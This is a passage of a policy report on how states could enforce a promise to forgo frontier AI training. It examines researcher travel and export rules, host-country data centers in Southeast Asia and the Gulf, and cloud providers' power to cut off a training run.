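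Ordinary export controls also apply to knowledge. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, explains that the definition of controlled technology most governments use includes technical assistance as well as documents. But the controls cover only information needed to make or use a listed item, and they generally exempt basic research and anything already public. Officials also have trouble detecting when knowledge crosses a border, since people can share it in a video call. A government could list methods for training frontier models, but it would have to distinguish them from what is already in the large published literature.

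### China's limits on travel

China has gone further and restricted the travel of the researchers themselves. Since early 2026 it has limited foreign trips by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). By September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed Beijing's approval, even for short trips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment. Beijing has long placed similar limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies.

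In March 2026, China reportedly barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country while officials were reviewing Meta's purchase of the company. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a Japanese briefing on China's new exit rules, mentions the case and adds that the rules give such bans a clear legal basis.

The rules took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other central authorities stop a citizen from leaving if the person has broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, two Chinese lawyers, stress that a person's job or employer alone is not enough to justify a ban. The rules also allow a ban of six months to three years, starting on the date of return, for a citizen whose illegal acts abroad harmed national security, according to Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations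 for the Control of Entry and Exit*.

If Song and Guan read Article 4 correctly, it cannot justify the approval system that Bloomberg described, because that system covers people based on their work and knowledge. Beijing may have other legal grounds for the system, or may rely on companies to cooperate.

Article 4 may soon cover many more researchers. On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of restricted and prohibited exports. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion or more weights. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, although the list is still a draft, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). They must register when they sell a technology abroad,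 license it abroad or pass control of it to a foreigner, and the ministry can add other triggers. An engineer who taught a listed method to a foreign employer without permission might then have broken the trade rules, which would be a ground for an exit ban.

China's limits are meant to keep its technology, which is the opposite of forgoing it, but a government that had promised to forgo frontier AI could use the same tools to stop its researchers from continuing the work elsewhere. A likely side effect, according to the Bloomberg report, is that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the restrictions apply to them.

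### Non-competes and visas

Companies can delay researchers' moves to rivals with non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. California refuses to enforce these clauses, which helps explain how easily people move among its AI companies. English courts enforce them if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used clauses of up to a year for some British staff, while continuing to pay them. Chinese law allows clauses of up to two years, with compensation.

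These clauses would do little to help a state keep a promise to other states. Only the employer can enforce them, and it may not want to. They also have no effect when a company transfers its own staff, as Google could do with its London researchers.

A researcher whose country has forgone frontier AI can move to a lab abroad only if the receiving state admits them. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the main American visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, for people outside the country. The next month China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers. A state outside an agreement would probably welcome experienced frontier researchers, so visa policy is most useful to the agreement if the richest destinations are members.

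Even a state that admits foreigners can restrict what they work on, as the United States did in June 2026 with its short-lived order on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary for a few purposes, including national security and public order. The restriction must also be consistent with the covenant's other rights.

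The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted the exception narrowly in 1999, writing that a state could not prevent people from leaving merely because they held state secrets. Knowing the training recipe of a commercial model therefore seems unlikely to justify stopping a researcher from leaving. The committee's interpretations do not bind states, but courts and governments take them seriously.

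China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not a party. Britain, France and the United States are parties, and a travel ban on AI researchers in any of them would be hard to defend under Article 12, which protects the right to leave any country. A ban limited to people under criminal investigation would be much easier to defend.

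The covenant leaves room for a state to let its researchers leave but make it a crime for its citizens to train frontier models abroad. Some arms-control treaties similarly require states to extend their criminal law to nationals overseas. To enforce such a law, the state would have to learn what its citizens were doing abroad and persuade another government to hand them over, which that government might refuse to do if the work was legal there.

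### Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands from 1972 for a Dutch engineering company. One of its customers was the Dutch partner in Urenco, a company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up to enrich uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch plant, translating German documents about an advanced centrifuge. At the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan with copied designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

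Pakistan was enriching uranium by the end of the 1970s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because he had not properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the authorities had let Khan go at the request of the CIA, which wanted to keep watching him.

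Several parts of the story would carry over to frontier AI. Urenco was a multinational project, and Khan took a German design while working as a foreign employee of a Dutch subcontractor, so Germany had no direct authority over him. The knowledge was useful mainly because he could also buy equipment from European suppliers. An AI researcher who left for a state outside an agreement would likewise need chips, and the agreement's members could refuse to sell them.

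Khan's case differs from the theft of a frontier model's weights. Pakistan still needed years of building and testing after he took the centrifuge drawings, but stolen weights work as soon as the thief has enough chips to run them. A researcher who steals nothing also differs from Khan. Much of what that person knows is already in published papers, and using ordinary professional skill for a new employer is usually legal, whereas Dutch prosecutors had a crime to charge Khan with.

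### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of weapons scientists lost most of their income. Western governments feared that states such as Iran or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists for civilian research. A similar center followed in Kyiv. Over two decades the Moscow center supported tens of thousands of scientists and engineers. Russia pulled out in 2015, and the center moved to Kazakhstan.

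It is hard to say whether the money worked. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists in 2002. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and those with Western grants were less willing. But the survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and those who won grants may have differed from the rest to begin with. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where the newer nuclear programs found their workforce if they were not recruiting unemployed Soviet scientists. If hardly anyone was recruiting them, the centers deserve less credit for the scientists who stayed.

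A center for AI researchers would face a different problem, because they are among the best-paid employees in the world. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and paying each of them $1 million would cost $5 billion a year. That is about what OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2024. A coalition of rich states could afford it, though the science centers never had nearly that much. Some researchers would still refuse a safe salary for other work because they want to build the most capable models.

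The cost of employing these researchers would depend on which other states had forgone frontier AI. If the United States and China had both done so, few employers could bid for their skills and salaries would fall, which would bring the situation closer to Russia's in 1992. If only Britain had done so, a British center would have to outbid Google for people whom Google could move to California.

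## Data centers in third countries

Developers often train models in a country where neither the company nor its researchers are based. Only that country's government, the host state, can send police to the data center or switch off its power. How much responsibility the host state should bear for the model depends on what it can find out about the work done there and what it gains from that work.

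### What a host state can do

A host state has the most leverage before construction, when the developer still needs land, permits and a grid connection. In July 2026 Thailand's energy council began requiring large investors to post a guarantee of 4.5 million baht for every megawatt they reserve, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows* (2026). Investors get half back once the site uses 50 percent of its planned capacity, and the rest at 70 percent. Thailand wants to stop companies from hoarding electricity, but a government could attach a ban on frontier training to the same permit.

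A state can tell the operator of a data center already running on its territory whom to serve, and Malaysia has used this power to support American rules. On November 24, 2026, the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reported that Malaysia's trade ministry responded the same day by advising operators not to host the seven firms, lease them space or provide them services. Days earlier, its trade minister had told operators to comply with new American restrictions on AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

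The host can also stop work at the site by cutting the power or seizing the machines, but the tenant may lose only a few hours of training. Training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, and a tenant that keeps a copy elsewhere can resume wherever it finds enough chips.

Seizure would also frighten other investors. Data centers and cloud services made up 35.2 percent (123.5 billion ringgit) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

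### What a host state cannot easily learn

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers based in China. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), found this understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Many also offer only colocation, supplying the building, electricity and cooling while tenants bring their own machines, so they may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Malaysia plans a law that would make data centers report their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, and expects to put the bill to Parliament in 2027.

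Those two figures would help to find large sites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list import records, heat images and power consumption among the ways to detect an undeclared data center. They also think officials could use a site's energy use to roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform.

Officials could not tell from the estimate what the operations were for. Suppose they read the meter at a 96-megawatt site. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the site could run nearly 70,000 of them. At full speed, those chips would reach the training limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁴ operations, in about four hours. If the chips were used all day to answer customers' questions instead of for training, the site might use about as much electricity.

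Inspectors could enter a data center, but the tenant controls the software on the machines. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably expose a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Malaysia can therefore detect a data center much more easily than it can detect frontier training inside it.

### How compute is spread among countries

The United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in October 2025, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It also gives counts in H100 equivalents, a unit that weights each chip by its performance: 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other members of the G7.

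These figures come from Epoch AI's list of large AI clusters, which it compiles from public reports. Epoch AI has estimated that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the shares describe a sample. The estimate cited by Richardson and colleagues put the American share at 54 percent.

The sample seems to miss much of Southeast Asia. If 1,079,000 H100 equivalents are 75 percent of the total, only about 50,000 remain for all countries outside the G7 and China combined. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia (summarized in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*). By the performance ratings in American export rules, those chips equal roughly 82,000 H100s, so this project alone would exceed the remainder.

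Malaysia had 55 data centers operating in November 2026 and had approved 117 projects in all, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). In the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore, customers had contracted for less than 400 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023. The Chinese magazine Caijing reported in August 2026 that the figure had passed 2.3 gigawatts. Much of that capacity serves ordinary websites and business software, so total capacity is a poor measure of frontier training.

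### Chinese models trained in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips, but for several years they apparently could rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review (2026) reports that this moved Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand up the list of advanced chip importers. A US rule of November 2026 now restricts large rentals.

Alibaba and ByteDance ran part of the training of their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times sources cited by Jacobs in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception, because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China. People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies had settled on training abroad, where the best chips were, and serving customers from data centers at home, which takes less powerful hardware.

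A facility in Johor shows how a rental can work. The New York Times, as summarized in Lowyat.NET's *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, described these steps:

1. Alibaba promises to become a customer of a regional company such as Megaspeed.
2. Megaspeed uses the promise to raise money from investors and buys Nvidia chips.
3. A data center company such as Malaysia's YTL houses the machines, which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, runs.
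4. Alibaba and its customers use the chips remotely, over cables that run through Singapore to China.

YTL called the claims speculative and said it supplies its customers with space, power, cooling and connections, but not computing. *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, by Mozur and Satariano, raised a separate concern about the same chips, that Alibaba provides services to China's military. Alibaba denies doing so.

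In March 2025, Apex, an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore, agreed to deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for Megaspeed's computing equipment, according to internal documents reviewed by Reuters and described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Reuters could not establish which deals went through or who used all the equipment. Speedmatrix also pledged computer equipment to Apex as security, in an agreement still active in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). If Malaysia seized those machines, a Chinese-owned creditor in Singapore might claim them.

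In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". China's embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. By November Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips in Europe that it could use remotely (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). If both reports are right, a Thai ban would have sent the company to another host country.

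### American labs in the Gulf and Britain

The Emirati company G42 is building a campus in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, where OpenAI is to be a main user. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), G42 pays for the campus and owns it, while OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies are expected to run the models, software and cloud services. The first phase would draw 1 gigawatt and hold about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. By the same export ratings, those chips would equal about 340,000 H100s, more than Epoch AI's count for all of China in 2025.

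The United States would keep some control over the site. Chavez reports that it was expected to require inspection rights, activity logs and a ban on Chinese technology and staff as conditions of the chip licenses. Talks were still going on when he wrote in October 2025. The following month, Washington approved the sale of up to 35,000 such chips to G42.

| | Johor, as the New York Times described it | Stargate UAE, as planned in 2025 |
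|---|---|---|
| Building and power | YTL, Malaysia | G42, United Arab Emirates |
| Day-to-day running of the computers | Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Singapore company | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies |
| Main user | Alibaba, China | OpenAI, United States |
| Outside government with a hold on the site | United States, through chip exports | United States, through chip exports and expected inspections |

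An Emirati promise to forgo frontier AI would give the government a clear duty at Stargate UAE, because a company close to the state owns the campus. The government could turn off the electricity, but it would depend on American companies or inspectors to learn what OpenAI was running there.

At one data center site in Saudi Arabia, Amazon is to operate the cloud together with the state-owned company Humain. At others, Humain would own and run the whole system, with Nvidia supplying the chips. The Saudi government could much more easily find out what happens at the sites Humain would own and run.

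OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British company Nscale, starting with up to 8,000 chips and perhaps growing to 31,000. It paused the project in April 2026. Until the site is built, the company can withdraw at little cost, and a host country that wants the investment has little power to demand conditions.

### When foreign law governs the data

Some states have offered to give up part of their authority over what they host. In 2017 Luxembourg agreed to house backups of Estonia's government records in a data center that its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. A 2018 Bahraini decree applies the law of a foreign customer's home state to data the customer stores with a cloud provider in Bahrain.

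Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025 would extend the idea to commercial AI. It describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government would use a data center for itself under its own law. In an extended hub, a company would run the data center for customers, also under the foreign state's law, once the two governments had made an agreement. In a virtual hub, an ordinary provider would serve foreign customers whose content was subject to the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had designated. The regulator took comments until May 14, 2025, and any law that follows may differ from the draft.

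These arrangements cover data, which includes a model's weights. If Saudi Arabia adopted the draft and also promised to forgo frontier AI, its inspectors might have no right to examine the files in a hub that would prove a breach, though it would still control the power lines. The other members of the agreement would want to know whether the guest state had made the same promise, because if it had not, no state with the right to examine the files would have a duty to do so.

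### One training run in several countries

In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber so that they could work on the same model. The two sites are farther apart than London and Berlin.

When several sites train one model, each processes different examples, and the sites then have to combine their updates to the model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, one full set of updates is 5.6 terabytes, which takes about 45 seconds to send over a one-terabit-per-second link. If a training step takes 30 seconds and the sites exchange updates after every step, the chips spend more time waiting than computing.

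Sites can instead train separately and combine their results less often. If they exchange updates every 100 steps, or 50 minutes of work, the same link adds only 1.5 percent to the training time, and a link a tenth as fast adds 15 percent. Compressing the updates reduces the added time further. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the same amount of compute tends to produce a slightly worse model.

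The American start-up Prime Intellect tested training one model across distant sites in 2024, using a model of 10 billion weights. The chips were busy 96 percent of the time when all the machines were in the United States and 83 percent when they were on three continents. That model was hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and no company has published the cost of training a frontier model this way. The reinforcement learning that companies do after pre-training is easier to split between sites, because machines can generate the model's practice answers almost independently.

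Under a rule based on place, a developer could exceed an agreed limit by splitting a training run among three host states, without any of them breaking its promise. Suppose all three have agreed to a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and the developer performs 6 × 10²⁴ in each country. The full run uses 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, although each state hosts only 60 percent of the limit. Drafters could prevent this by counting the whole run wherever its parts are. The American rule of November 2026 does something similar for rented chips by adding up the capacity of linked data centers, including those linked only digitally.

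If a developer split a training run across several countries, each host would need to know what its neighbors' data centers were doing. Megaspeed's records include projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so one company's equipment can easily fall under three governments, although nothing in the records indicates that anyone split a run. The developer, and perhaps the cloud provider, would have the complete record of such a run.

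### Does the host train the model?

One could argue that the state where the chips run should count as the state that trains the model. That state can stop the work without any other government's help, and it earns taxes and investment from the site. If host states had no duty, a developer could escape any agreement by renting machines abroad.

Officials in host countries tend to see their countries' role as more modest. Supavudh Saicheua, who chairs Thailand's economic planning council, said in an interview for The Nation Thailand's *AI Won't Transform Thailand's Economy* (2026) that the country occupies only the "back-end" of the AI industry. He doubted that this role was worth giving up land, water and electricity. Malaysia's trade ministry has said that it will not let others use the country to get around export controls, which implies that it attributes the forbidden conduct to others.

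The tenant is a better guide to who is training a model than the host country or the owner of the chips, because the tenant chooses the data and the method, starts the run and takes the weights. Garcia Herrero (2026) explains in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented computing because they need advanced chips to compete with American companies. If Alibaba trains a Qwen model in Johor, Malaysia does not become able to build the next one. Aolani, the cloud company in ByteDance's Malaysian project, points out that its customers do not own the chips, but owning chips has little to do with who ends up with the model.

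Holding only the host state responsible would also excuse the tenant's home state. China could promise that nobody would train a frontier model on Chinese soil while its companies kept training them in Johor, and Malaysia would be the state in breach. Malaysia would then have to expel the tenant or leave the agreement, and the tenant could move to a country that had never joined.

A host state can reasonably promise to keep forbidden training off its territory, because it can refuse permits, demand customers' names and cut the power. But the tenant's home state needs to make a promise too, because the host may not know what its tenants are training. If Alibaba were training a forbidden model in Johor, Malaysia could act against the run once it found out, but the Chinese government would be in a much better position to ask the company what it was training.

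## Cloud providers and the power to stop a training run

The company that operates a data center usually knows far more about the work inside it than the local government does. Officials in Johor can measure a data center's electricity use, but the cloud provider knows who rented the chips, how many, and for how long. It can also cut off the customer's access from an office on another continent. If that power amounts to control over the customer, the provider's home state has leverage over training runs in countries where its police have no authority.

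### What an operator can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, is the first full account of how cloud providers could help regulate AI. It compares providers with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and question suspicious payments. It also counts companies that run data centers only for themselves, such as Meta, as providers, so that no company can avoid the rules by calling its training internal.

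A cloud provider knows the name of the customer it bills, but that customer may be a reseller or a subsidiary. A proper check therefore requires finding out who will use the chips.

The bill also depends on chip-hours, which set an upper limit on how much training a customer can have done. Ten thousand H100 chips running at full speed for 30 days perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Training runs often reach less than half of full speed, so a customer who rented that many chips for a month probably did not train a model with much more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider that tracked chip-hours during a run could warn a regulator before the run crossed a limit.

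Network traffic helps distinguish training from other work. In pre-training, thousands of chips exchange updates every few seconds, and little data leaves the cluster. A service that answers customers' questions sends small amounts of data to the internet all day and gets busier when its users are awake. Heim and colleagues think that providers could probably tell large-scale training from large-scale use with information they already collect. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model generating practice answers looks a lot like a model serving customers. Checking the customer's code or data would settle more cases, but it raises questions about privacy and feasibility that Heim and colleagues leave open.

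If a developer splits its work among several providers, each one sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report in a standard form so that a regulator can combine the reports.

### What an operator can do

Heim and colleagues consider record-keeping the easiest of the providers' tasks because providers already do it. The records let officials find out afterwards who trained a model.

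A provider could also withhold a large cluster until the customer proved that it had notified the government of its training run or obtained a license. If a job looked suspicious once it was running, the provider could reduce the number of chips or slow the customer's access while officials investigated. As a last resort, it could switch off the job or close the account.

Closing an account can do more damage than cutting the power, because the provider often also stores the customer's weights. A careful lab will keep copies elsewhere. One 5.6-terabyte set of Kimi K3's weights takes about seven and a half minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

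Providers can do all this under their own terms of service, without any law, but their contracts may slow them down. Anthropic's May 2026 deal to rent computers from Elon Musk's SpaceX lets either side end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Pre-training takes weeks or months, so many runs could finish within the notice period, whereas a government order would take effect sooner.

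Little of the 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues, which built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, has become law. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train the biggest models and to be able to shut down the computing those customers use, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. California's later law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act place their main obligations on developers. European data centers of 500 kilowatts or more must report their energy use and data traffic, but for environmental reasons. The American chip rules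 of November 2026 place obligations on some operators in order to enforce export controls.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

A government that wanted to work through operators would first need to know where its own companies operate. Richardson and colleagues tried to find out for every country except the United States. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about data center projects in each of 193 countries and checked the sources by hand. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

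Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used the money invested as a proxy for compute. That makes a large difference to the result:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of projects with reported AI use | Share of investment in those projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
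| From another country | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but their projects are much larger than average. They accounted for all the investment with a known operator in 26 countries, and Chinese companies did so in eight.

The largest weakness is that some operators are unidentified. The American share of investment is about 75 percent among projects with a known operator, but across all projects it could be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of the unidentified operators is American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. The proxy is also rough, since construction wages differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Chinese projects are probably missing, because China discloses little about its supercomputers. Data collection ended before G42 and OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, so the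 sample predates some of the biggest AI projects abroad.

The study's definition of an operator is also broad, covering any company that ran a site or provided cloud services there. The starting list included Equinix, which mainly rents space to customers who bring their own machines, although the researchers checked each case. An American company of that kind could end a lease if Washington ordered it to, but it could not report what the tenant was training. The 48 percent figure is therefore a better guide to where the United States could make a legal claim than to where it could recognize a forbidden training run.

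Even a state with a good legal claim would probably need the host country's cooperation. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States will have to negotiate with the countries where its companies operate.

### The labs' suppliers and shareholders

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in all, and for years OpenAI could use only Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). When OpenAI needed more chips than Microsoft could supply, it turned to Oracle and later Amazon. It also agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The restructuring that month left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI, a share that has since fallen. Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI for roughly 5 percent, according to a July 2026 Financial Times report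 cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Anthropic has spread its purchases among more suppliers. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) counts seven in the company's prospectus, with contracts totaling about $637 billion. SpaceX, Google and Amazon each account for 17 to 19 percent of that sum, and the other suppliers are Microsoft, Broadcom, Lambda and the British company Nscale. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

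Anthropic also reportedly leases some of its chips through financiers. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal of about $36 billion in which a special-purpose company buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for data centers in several American states.

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but have few votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that normally carries no votes. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust with no financial stake will generally choose most of the directors.

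Mistral, the French lab, relies less on American clouds. In June 2025 it announced its own cloud service, starting with 18,000 Nvidia chips at a site south of Paris. The Dutch company ASML, which paid €1.3 billion for about 11 percent of Mistral, has been its largest shareholder since September 2025. Microsoft invested €15 million in 2024 and sells access to Mistral's models.

| Lab | Suppliers of computing | Suppliers' stake in the lab |
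|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others | Microsoft, under 27 percent; Amazon, about 5 percent |
| Anthropic | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Broadcom, Nscale, Lambda | Amazon and Google are among the largest shareholders, mostly without votes |
| Mistral | Its own site in France, as well as outside clouds | Microsoft, a small investment |

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

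No government is known to have ordered a cloud provider to stop a frontier training run. The closest cases involve ordinary business software, and the customers had a harder time replacing their supplier than a big lab would.

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13 percent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in India. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, citing European Union sanctions, according to Mint's *SAP India challenges order to restore software services to Nayara Energy*. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had not discussed the decision or given notice (Mishra 2025, *Delhi HC to hear Nayara's plea for service restoration from Microsoft*). The judge agreed on July 28 to hear the case. Microsoft restored the service before the end of the month, and Nayara withdrew its suit.

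An American company had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer, although India does not recognize those sanctions and the United States had not issued them. A provider's headquarters is a poor guide to which governments can influence it, since a company with large sales in Europe also has reasons to comply with EU law. Microsoft restored the refinery's service before any court ruled, so the case does not establish that an Indian court could have forced it to do so.

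In a parallel case that went further, the German software company SAP had stopped supporting Nayara's systems in the same month. SAP argued that, as a group headquartered in Germany, it had to follow EU sanctions everywhere, according to Mint's *Delhi High Court directs SAP to restore software services to Nayara Energy*. On September 21, 2026, Justice Vikas Mahajan ordered SAP's Indian subsidiary to resume support, a ruling also covered in Business Today's *Nayara Energy gets interim court relief* (2026). He held that, at this interim stage, the sanctions did not excuse the company from its contract in India, and noted that Nayara supplies roughly 8 percent of the country's energy. SAP appealed, and on November 18 the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order for the support to continue.

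The first order against SAP came fourteen months after it suspended service, long enough to ruin a training schedule. But an AI lab in India could try the same argument if an American provider cut it off to keep a US promise to forgo frontier AI. If the chips were in India, an Indian judge could order the provider's local subsidiary to reconnect them and punish it for refusing. The judge could still fine the subsidiary if the chips were in Virginia, but could not restart them. Providers could reduce the risk by including in every contract a right to suspend service when their home government requires it.

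### The International Criminal Court's email

On February 6, 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague (*Life under sanctions*). That May, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address (*Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

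Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court when Khan's account was disconnected. Smith's denial and the disconnection can both be true, because Khan could lose his account while the rest of the court kept its services.

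Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further on February 10, 2026, telling British members of Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off. One member, Charlie Maynard, replied that Khan had been cut off all the same, and "this could happen to us" (Business and Trade Committee, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026 transcript). Microsoft later apologized for an "inaccuracy" in the testimony, according to a Register story carried by Ground News (*Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*). The company still maintains that it never suspended services to the court as a whole (*Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*).

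Who disabled Khan's account is still in dispute, but he lost it because of an American sanction, although he is British and worked in the Netherlands. If the court disabled it to protect the rest of its service, the threat of a cut-off was enough without Microsoft having to act. A lab that depended on one American provider might likewise drop a forbidden project before anyone cut off its access to chips.

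The threat may work less well the second time. The court reportedly decided later in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Microsoft has tried to reassure other governments. Milward told the members of Parliament that the company would defend its government customers in American courts, and described Azure Local, a version of its cloud that can run some work for a time without a connection to Microsoft. Such a product protects the customer against a foreign order, and would also make it harder for Microsoft to see what the customer was doing.

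### Does the provider control the lab?

A cloud provider arguably has effective control of any lab that rents its chips, because the lab cannot train without them and the provider can withdraw them within minutes. The provider often owns part of the lab as well.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best evidence for this view. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing but had no seat on its board, and it learned that the board was dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, only just before the announcement. Microsoft then helped to reverse the decision, offering jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

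Microsoft's influence depended on more than chips, because OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back and Microsoft could afford to employ them. OpenAI has since added other large suppliers, so it could now survive losing Microsoft's computing more easily.

A provider's power over its customer is also mostly the power to refuse service. The provider does not choose the training data or method, and it cannot make the lab start a run. Renting out chips does not by itself give it the model's weights, although Microsoft has negotiated a license to OpenAI's models. An AI company's parent has all of these powers. Alphabet can decide what Google DeepMind trains, a power Amazon lacks over Anthropic.

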